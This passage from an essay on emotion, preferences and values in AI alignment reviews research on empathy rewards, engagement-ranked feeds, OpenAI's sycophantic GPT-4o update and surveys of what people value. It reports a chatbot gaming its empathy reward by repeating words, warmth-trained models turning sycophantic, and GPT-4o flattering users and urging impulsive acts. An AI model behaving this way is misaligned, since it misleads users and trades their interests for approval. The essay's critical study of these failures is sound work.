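Besides the emotion advantage, the system receives a reward over the whole dialogue that depends on whether the customer got what he came for. The researchers train for both because, they write, a pleasant style doesn't guarantee success at the task, and a successful dialogue can still be unpleasant. They report that this improved task success and users' sentiment overall, but had a mixed effect on the accuracy of what the system said. Most of the difference in behaviour came when the system had to recover from a misunderstanding,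 ask for clarification or end the conversation.

This combination is easy to use for a booking, because there is a record of whether the room was booked. The brothers' case has no such record, so a developer would have to decide what counts as success. It might be a letter, a reconciliation, or the man's considered decision to leave things as they are.

### When the reward for empathy goes wrong

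Emotion rewards are open to the same kind of exploitation as any other reward. Law, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique*, built a Mandarin chatbot to guide people through a form of self-help therapy in which they imagine caring for themselves as children. They trained a model to rewrite plain sentences in a more empathetic way, and used a classifier that scored each rewriting for empathy as part of the reward. The complete reward had three weighted parts:

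reward = wₑ × empathy + w_f × fluency + wₛ × faithfulness to the original meaning.

The last part was there to keep the model from writing something very caring but unrelated to the original sentence. Fluency included a penalty for repeating words. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model began repeating empathetic words and other keywords, which increased its reward. The classifier's score rose even though saying "I'm so sorry" five times isn't five times as sympathetic as saying it once.

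This failure was easy to see and fix, and the researchers read every sentence before the chatbot could use it. A model that has learned to praise people slightly more than they deserve would be harder to catch, because each sentence would look fine by itself.

In a five-day trial with 42 people, 85% of those who used the chatbot version trained by reinforcement learning agreed that it seemed highly empathetic, compared with 86% for a version trained mainly by imitating empathetic sentences. The groups were small, and the reinforcement learning version did better on sounding natural. But there was no evidence in the trial that rewarding empathy made the chatbot seem more empathetic than showing it good examples did.

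Imitation also has problems. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues trained language models on warmer versions of ordinary answers. A language model wrote these versions under instructions to express empathy for the user's situation, validate their feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", as though writing to a trusted friend, while keeping all the facts unchanged. The models trained on these answers still made more errors than the original models and were more sycophantic.

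If the rewriting followed its instructions, the warm models' training data contained no false answers that the original models hadn't given. The warm models seem to have learned to make errors along with the warm manner. One possible reason is that people who comfort each other in pretraining text also tend to agree with each other, so training a model to be comforting also makes it somewhat more agreeable. A friend who says "you did everything you could" at a funeral is being kind, and few people would check whether it is true. The same sentence from a chatbot could be dangerous if the user is asking whether they gave a child the right dose of medicine.

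The result shows that instructions to keep the facts don't guarantee accuracy, but not that training for warmth must reduce it. The booking system had a separate reward for getting the task right, and a developer could similarly train for warmth and check the facts at the same time.

### Recognizing a feeling, improving it, and serving what it is about

A woman finds a lump in her breast. She is afraid, and she asks a chatbot whether it could be nothing. A developer might want the chatbot to do three different things about her fear, and the experiments measure them to different degrees.

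An AI system could recognize the fear, since such systems are fairly good at identifying emotions when there are few categories. The larger version of Law and colleagues' emotion classifier chose the correct emotion out of four for about 90% of written Mandarin sentences. But recognizing fear doesn't determine how the system should respond, because someone could use the same information to help a person or to swindle them.

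It could make her feel better, which is what the *CheerBots* reward measures and most of what RLVER's reward measures. The quickest way is probably to tell her, truthfully, that most lumps are harmless, and say nothing more. Her score might rise from 20 to 85 in two turns.

Or it could serve her health, which is what she fears for. It would then have to get her to a doctor, and she might still be frightened when the conversation ends. The reward for task success in the booking system comes closest to this, since it would count whether she had made an appointment. RLVER can also reward this if the simulated woman's hidden intention is to find the courage to have the lump examined, because then good advice makes her feel better. But whoever writes the scenario has to think of that intention, and if the hidden intention is to be reassured, RLVER will reward reassurance instead.

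Easing fear and addressing what the person fears often go together in the end, since the woman will feel much better after a good result. Grief is different, because the woman with her dead sister's letters can't do anything to bring her sister back, and neither can any reply.

A developer could test for the difference without real patients by having the simulator predict the year after a simulated conversation and then score the person's feelings again. Suppose reassurance alone takes the woman with the lump to 85 that night and to 10 a year later, after a late diagnosis, while urging her to see a doctor takes her to 45 and then to 80. RLVER's reward would favour the first reply by 0.85 to 0.45, and a reward based on the later score would favour the second by 0.8 to 0.1. The test would depend on how accurate the simulator's guesses about the year were, and someone would have to decide how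 much weight to give the person's feelings that night. It would also miss any loss that the person never discovers, like the widow's if nobody notices the swapped ring.

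## What deployed systems and their users show

In RLVER, the users were simulated, and a language model predicted their emotions. Social media feeds and chatbots have real users, and companies adjust these systems based on what people click on, how long they stay and which replies they like. Researchers have compared the results with what users say they want and how they say they feel.

### Anger in the feed

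In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Such a ranking treats engagement as a revealed preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the ranking that outsiders ran without access to the company's systems.

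In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all of these tweets, about twenty each, in random order. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author was expressing, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

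The chronological tweets were there because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows ten furious commentators will see fury however the platform sorts it. The difference between the two feeds shows what the ranking added to those choices:

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
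| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.47 would mean a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time.

Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey with the ranked feed, including sadness (0.09), anxiety (0.12) and happiness (0.12). The researchers had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings that bring users back.

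Anger alone doesn't show that a feed serves someone badly. A woman who volunteers at an animal shelter may be furious to read that the council is closing it, and still be glad she found out. Her anger would reflect how much the shelter matters to her. The participants, however, were less keen to see more of the political tweets the ranking had picked, which suggests that their anger was usually less welcome than hers. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased the time people spent but chose political tweets they wanted less, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict. For tweets in general, though, people slightly preferred the ranked feed.

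### A feed built from stated preferences

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was bound to match people's stated preferences. Its emotional effects are more informative, because feelings played no direct part in the selection. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranking, and readers' own feelings differed in the same way.

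This is some evidence that people's stated preferences carry information about their feelings. The evidence would be stronger if participants had answered the two questions on different days. They answered both questions about each tweet in one sitting, so they may have said "no" to a tweet because it had just annoyed them.

The new feed also had a drawback. People had asked for a more pleasant feed, and they got one partly because it contained fewer tweets from the political side they opposed. That reduction also explained almost all of the drop in partisanship. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side, and readers came away with much the same opinions of the two sides as they did from Twitter's ranking.

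Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from Twitter's own ranking. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that readers would welcome. The researchers also tried ranking tweets without political hostility first when readers wanted several tweets equally. This greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing what people saw.

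But no participant had asked for that rule, and users can rarely express such a wish by clicking. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, point out that someone may want public debate to support democracy and never see a post where a click would express that. They propose recommenders built on language models, so that people could describe their aims in words.

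Companies already use stated preferences to some extent. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that this can help keep users. But survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, and platforms earn more from advertising when people spend more time on them.

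The audit took a snapshot of each feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Its findings about immediate feelings may not carry over to lasting attitudes. In experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, changing the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between supporters of different parties.

### When a reply counts as wanting more

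In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feed of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024 with its users' values. They asked 715 American users how important each of 19 values was to them, taking the values from a later version of the Schwartz list that PrefPalette used. They then used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts each person followed, and checked which posts X's ranking promoted.

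They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People mostly follow accounts that share their values, with a correlation of 0.30. The results for promotion and for people's own behaviour were:

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
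| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The ranking tended to promote posts about following rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring for others and being dependable. Averaged over all users, the values it promoted correlated negatively with the values they held. In a replication, though, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and stayed negative for Democrats (−0.20).

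Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People often reply to posts they object to, and in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of liking a photograph of a friend's baby and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photograph scores

0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127.

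Her late mother was a nurse, and she has a 1% chance of liking a post that mocks nurses but a 2% chance of replying to it. That post scores

0.01 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.55,

more than four times as much.

Her reply contains information about what has emotional value for her. She is angry because her mother gave her life to nursing, and anyone reading the reply would see that she cares about nurses and would rather not come across such posts. The ranking formula misuses this information because it is built on the assumption that people want more of whatever they respond to. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is false in her case.

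The evidence about replies is limited. The researchers recorded 961 engagements from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They call for an experiment to test whether replying to hostile posts causes X to show more of them.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that such errors persist because quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system built to predict accurately will mostly learn the reactions. What the system then shows people affects the behaviour it learns from next. Lerman presents no new data but cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people saw unknown songs listed by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs with an early lead pulled further ahead, different songs became hits in different groups, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its popularity.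 Click data therefore partly reflect what the system showed people.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. Within days it was clear that the updated model flattered people. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

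OpenAI admitted in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this change, together with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

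A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone setting out to reward flattery. Suppose ChatGPT can give the man who quarrelled with his brother a frank reply or a flattering one, with these invented scores out of 10:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

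The scores of the two replies don't change, but once thumbs ratings count for more than half of the total, training pushes the model towards the flattering reply. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the positive results and released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

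The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judged it by thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use, so the trial measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded in training. RLVER had the same weakness when one language model played the users in both training and testing. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something because they asked instead whether the model was behaving as it should.

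OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to how ChatGPT remembers users, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation is still plausible, because Sharma and colleagues had already found that raters tend to reward agreement.

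A preferentist could say that OpenAI measured the wrong preferences, and long-term satisfaction will probably be a better measure. But the man might be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always took his side, and never learn that his brother had been waiting for a letter.

### Flattering advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which some participants got advice about a conflict with another person from a sycophantic model, and others got it from a model that didn't flatter them. Those who got flattering advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet in two of the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model higher for quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

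A developer who saw all three of these ratings agree might take that as strong evidence that the flattering model was better, even though none of them measures what happened to the relationship.

The researchers also found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This offers some support for the preferentist's appeal to ignorance. If flattering advice works partly by leaving the other person out, someone reminded of their brother's side of the story might have rated the advice differently.

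However, being willing to repair a conflict isn't always good; a woman who has decided to stop seeing a cruel former partner may be better off less willing. The experiments also measured what people intended soon after reading the advice, not what they did or whether they regretted it. They show that people can prefer advice that makes them less inclined to mend a relationship, but to show that the advice went against what those people valued, researchers would also need to know how much each relationship meant to them.

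### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of longer use, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more expressive and engaging voice. Separately, they randomly assigned each person to discuss set personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), set impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

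On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. All of them used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who didn't, and they note that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the required minutes, so a man whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

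People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for those who typed. For a given amount of use, however, the voice users were less emotionally dependent on it. So a version of a chatbot that people use for longer doesn't necessarily make them more dependent, although heavy users within the trial did tend to be more dependent. Because the voice affected how long people talked, adjusting for time meant that the researchers were no longer comparing groups that differed only by chance.

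Participants given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. A developer who wanted only to reduce loneliness might wrongly steer people away from such topics. Someone who spends five minutes recalling a treasured memory of a dead sister may miss her more and still be glad to have done it.

These effects were small, and most participants used the chatbot lightly. After the first week, their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

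### A few heavy users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, searched more than three million real conversations for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, compulsive use and dependence. To protect privacy, they had a language model read the conversations. When it found one of these themes, it then checked for more specific details, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name.

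Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed any given sign of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people showed the signs about as often throughout the study, while small groups came to show them more or less often.

An average can hide such a group almost completely. If 990 people out of 1,000 never turn to a chatbot for comfort and the other ten do so in half of their conversations, the average share is 0.5%. A company testing a new model on a random thousand users could make those ten people much worse off while barely changing its overall figures. Siththaranjan and colleagues' grieving raters were a much larger group, at 40% of the total.

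The language model's labels are rough. Phang and colleagues checked them against a small set of examples, and long conversations are more likely to trigger a label by mistake. But the labels did correspond to what people reported. Among around 400 users who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of affection and of seeking support.

### Missing GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

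We can't tell from protests alone how many people felt this way, because the users who minded most were the most likely to complain. But nine months before the withdrawal, Phang and colleagues had surveyed 4,076 people and found signs of the attachment. Both heavy users and a random sample of voice users seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress about such changes. Only a minority in each group thought of ChatGPT as a friend.

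The attachment was at least partly a product of training. OpenAI's rewards depended partly on whether users liked the model's responses, and people tend to become fond of things that companies design to be likeable. But the flattering April update can't be the main explanation, because users had it for only a few days and OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months earlier.

Knowing where an attachment came from doesn't tell us whether to respect it. Breeders have selected dogs for friendliness over many generations, but we don't tell a grieving owner that her grief is therefore a mistake. One could object that a dog is fond of its owner, while a user may wrongly believe that GPT-4o was fond of them. That would be a good reason to discount some users' grief, but not the grief of a user who had no such belief and simply missed the conversations.

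Scheffler's conditions for valuing something help tell these cases apart. Suppose a novelist has discussed every chapter with GPT-4o for a year. When OpenAI withdraws it, he is sad, and on reflection he thinks his sadness is appropriate. A student is just as upset, but she had been getting up at three in the morning to talk to the model and had often wished she could stop. The novelist valued GPT-4o. The student is more like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and losing the model might turn out to be a relief for her.

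So the attachment can be both an emotional value and a product of optimisation. A company can respect it by giving people notice, letting them keep their conversations and helping them find a replacement. But this is no reason to train the next model to produce more attachment. If developers rewarded a model for how much people would miss it, its best strategy might be to discourage the student from sleeping and the novelist from showing his chapters to friends.

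Bringing GPT-4o back for subscribers doesn't reveal what OpenAI thought it owed these users, since the decision also made commercial sense.

### Measuring reliance

When OpenAI released the April update, its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the checks a model had to pass. In October 2025, the company announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, which requires it to decide what counts as reliance.

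Participants in the MIT trial answered a questionnaire about how distressed they would be without the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it. This is very close to asking whether the chatbot has emotional value for them. The novelist and the student could give identical answers and get the same high score for dependence. A developer who trained a model to lower that score would be trying to stop both of them from caring about the chatbot. Also asking whether they wish they needed it less would help to distinguish them.

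Lerman recommends that researchers measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, and also collect direct reports of wellbeing. This is good advice, but researchers would still have to choose between the measures when they conflict. On Twitter, the time people spent, their stated wishes and their anger led to different conclusions about the same political tweets, and there is no agreed standard for deciding which of these comes closest to what people value.

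Outsiders also have trouble tracing a result to its cause. Epstein and colleagues took the reply weight from code published in 2023 but collected feeds in 2024, and X could have changed the weight in between. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the April training with the thumbs signal removed to see whether the flattery disappears.

Who takes part may also skew the results. The MIT trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (about 39%) finished. Those who dropped out may have found ChatGPT dull or noticed that they were using it too much. Phang and colleagues surveyed users only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode they were studying was at first available only on phones.

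A company could learn more by asking people about its advice much later. Six months after the man asked whether to write to his brother, OpenAI could show him ChatGPT's reply again and ask whether it had helped. By then he would know whether the silence had continued and how he felt about it. But he could answer only if he still used ChatGPT, and the people who most regretted its advice might be the most likely to have stopped using it.

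## What people say they value when asked

A man choosing between two chatbot answers has no chance to mention that he misses his brother, but he could in a questionnaire or an interview. Psychologists have asked people about their values for decades, and some AI researchers now do the same, hoping to learn what they can't from people's choices.

### Rating values by importance

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known theory behind such questionnaires, and both PrefPalette and the study of X's feed used versions of his list of values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory as the view that values are beliefs, closely linked to emotions, that guide which actions people choose. For example, people who value independence are upset when a controlling parent threatens it and happy when they can enjoy it. This is close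 to Scheffler's condition that people who value something are susceptible to a range of emotions about it. According to Schwartz, the same basic values exist in every culture and stay fairly stable in adults, but people rank them differently.

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate a list of values from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later questionnaire describes a person, such as someone who likes to do things in his own original way, and asks how much the respondent resembles him, without using the word "value". Because some people rate everything highly, researchers usually compare each rating with the person's own average. Suppose a man gives 6 to benevolence (concern for the people he is close to), and his ratings average 5.5. His sister gives it 5, and her ratings average 3.5. Benevolence scores 0.5 for him and 1.5 for her, so it has a higher priority among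 her values even though she gave it a lower rating.

These scores predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that express them. The link was strong for tradition and stimulation (the wish for novelty and excitement), moderate for power and pleasure, and weak for security, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide the link. Most people help their friends because others expect it, whether or not benevolence ranks high among their values. If so, we can't learn much about how highly people value benevolence by watching them help, and the weak link doesn't mean that they misreport it.

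The survey also doesn't record whom a person cares about. A man who has lunch with his brother every Sunday and a man who hasn't spoken to his brother for years could both give benevolence a 6.

### From a slogan to a value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to get more specific answers by interviewing people about choices they had made. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open and wants one where they can talk intimately, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what they care about. The researchers call a set of such criteria a value if people often use them together and see paying attention to them as part of living well.

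They tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It works as follows:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.
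2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making such choices. If the reply is a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask for a personal story, or about someone the participant admires.
3. The chatbot sets aside criteria that are only means to an end and puts the rest on a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.
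4. A language model merges cards that would lead people to attend to exactly the same things.
5. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person in the story became wiser.
6. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The values and arrows together form the "moral graph".

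The researchers call a new value "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with something else. Participants agreed, for example, that a parent trying to motivate a child becomes wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Both are ways to foster a sense of achievement, and igniting curiosity works better. Participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, so the graph leaves those two unordered. This is an advantage over a reward model, which has to give every answer a number.

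To find the leading values, the researchers use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose 40 people say B is wiser than A, and only eight people compare B with D, five of whom say D is wiser. If the researchers counted votes, B would win. In the standard PageRank formula, each value starts with 0.15 and receives 85% of the score of any value that points only to it. Here A points to B, and B points to D, so A scores 0.15, B scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39. D wins because most of B's score is added to its own. This helps when the five people know something the 40 don't, but it also gives them a lot of influence if they are wrong.

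### What the interviews found

The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented. After seeing where their value had ended up, 89% also thought its position was fair, including many whose value hadn't won.

These are impressive figures for a process that dealt with abortion. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so a "yes" may partly reflect how persuasive the story was. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to have GPT-4 write equally convincing stories in which people's values change in the opposite direction.

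Participants judged a value wise for their question about as often when it came from someone discussing a different question (38.3%) as when it came from someone discussing the same one (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalize. It could also mean that some cards are vague enough to suit almost any question, which is the fault the researchers find in other methods.

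They also hoped the graph would bring expert knowledge to the top. Among 60 participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which 22% expressed. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is encouraging, but only one example.

One interview shows how feelings can get lost when a chatbot summarizes what someone values. The participant first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion would be murder. When asked about a decision of her own, she recalled being scared and worried at college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible. The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users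 keep to their religious beliefs.

The interview brought out much more than the slogan, but the card omits her fear and her concern for others' feelings. It does list feelings of loyalty and blessing, which she hadn't mentioned. She called the card accurate, then objected that she couldn't encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith. The chatbot kept the wording, and she agreed to it "only with fellow Christians".

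Particular people also tend to disappear from the cards. If the man who has quarrelled with his brother took part, his card might list chances to repair a family bond as something for ChatGPT to look for. The language model would merge his card with those of other people who attend to the same things, and nothing on the merged card would be about his brother. This makes sense for guiding a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but it is less helpful for finding out what has emotional value for this man.

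A preferentist could fairly add that the moral graph is itself built from comparisons, and that calling one value wiser than another expresses a preference between values, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. But the method also records what people are comparing and the situation in which they compare it, which a click on answer A does not. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would prefer such a model's advice.

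### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Lowe et al., 2025) extends this approach and calls for "thick models of value". It argues that a ranking of options is too thin because it doesn't distinguish a lasting value from a passing impulse. Free text has the opposite problem, since people can write anything and call it a value. A thick model gives values enough structure for a system to check whether something is a value and to apply it in a new situation. A values card is one example, since its format excludes slogans such as "abortion is murder".

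The idea is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' earlier point that people build preferences out of concepts like honesty, and is still more of a research programme than a tested method. A thick model could in principle record that a man cares about his brother in particular and would grieve if his brother died, but someone would have to design it to do so.

### What people ask of an AI

Interviews take time, and a short written answer is a cheaper way to let people use their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 such answers from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. The survey had asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI language model should always behave. One researcher coded every answer for the values it mentioned, with these results for a few of them:

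| Value | People who asked for it | Mixed or unclear | People who rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness, friendship or love | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Acting like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Seeking a relationship with the user | 43 | 2 | 15 |
| Influencing the user's opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and nobody asked for the opposite. But people meant different things by it. Most just wanted facts or accuracy. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, some wanted it to rely on experts or peer review, and others wanted it to say unpopular or politically incorrect things. An answer about vaccines that follows expert consensus would satisfy some of these people and annoy others.

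People can want the truth and still not recognize it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between survey participants and chatbots. Twelve replies made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the reply with the most errors. The numbers are tiny, but a preferentist could fairly cite them, since these users probably chose badly because they didn't know the facts.

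Twenty-three percent of respondents asked for some form of kindness. Many wanted the AI to be friendly or patient. Some asked for empathy, emotional support or a virtual friend, and a few wanted it to encourage people in severe distress to seek help. Others found the idea of a human-like AI creepy or worried that it would replace human relationships. One person wrote that although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way". People can evidently want comforting words from a chatbot without believing it has feelings.

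Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for kindness, though the researchers were exploring the data rather than testing a prediction. The count of answers asking for kindness is also rough, because a second coder who checked a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first, and kindness was one of the categories they understood differently.

The answers were also short, about 40 words on average, and people tend to mention whatever is on their minds. Nobody asked for meaning in life or a sense of belonging, but this hardly shows that people don't value them, because the question was about how an AI should behave, and few people would think of telling a chatbot to provide a sense of belonging. People also didn't have to say what they would give up. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, language models trained to be warmer made more errors, so someone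 who asks for both warmth and truth may have to accept less of one. Asking people to choose between answers has an advantage here over asking what they want, because choosing one answer means giving up the other.

### What one person means by "respect"

If a word like "truthful" covers several wishes, a developer could ask each person what they mean by it. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) did this for "respect". In the study, 21 people watched a simple simulation in which four characters each own an orchard, and were asked whether one of the characters was acting respectfully. A chatbot then guessed what each participant's judgements depended on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested other things to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage.

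Participants used 12 different criteria in total. One person used a single criterion, three used seven, and only two participants used the same set. The researchers then had a language model predict each person's judgements of new scenes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful scenes) was 68% when given the whole conversation and 59% when given only the participant's first explanations. A neural network trained on everyone's judgements together scored 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

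Asking people to reflect helped and pooling their judgements did badly, although the participants were few and all came from one institution. It is unclear whether the conversation uncovered what people already meant, because they judged the test scenes after talking to the chatbot. Someone who had never thought about garbage might have adopted the chatbot's suggestion, since people can sincerely endorse a definition they have only just reached. This would fit the view that people construct their preferences as they go.

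### How alignment researchers use the word

Researchers are often vague about what they mean by values. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and 91% didn't say which group's values they meant. Only 3% gave what the reviewers call a thick description, one that describes values in the context of the lives of the people who hold them.

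The 82% probably overstates how common the substitution is in writing on AI and values generally, because the reviewers drew their sample from papers that cite work on learning from preferences, and such papers are likely to be about preferences. The reviewers started from four highly cited papers, including those by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues that established RLHF for chatbots. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by number of citations and kept the 94 that dealt with values as a central concern. The 82% is still informative about the research closest to how companies train chatbots.

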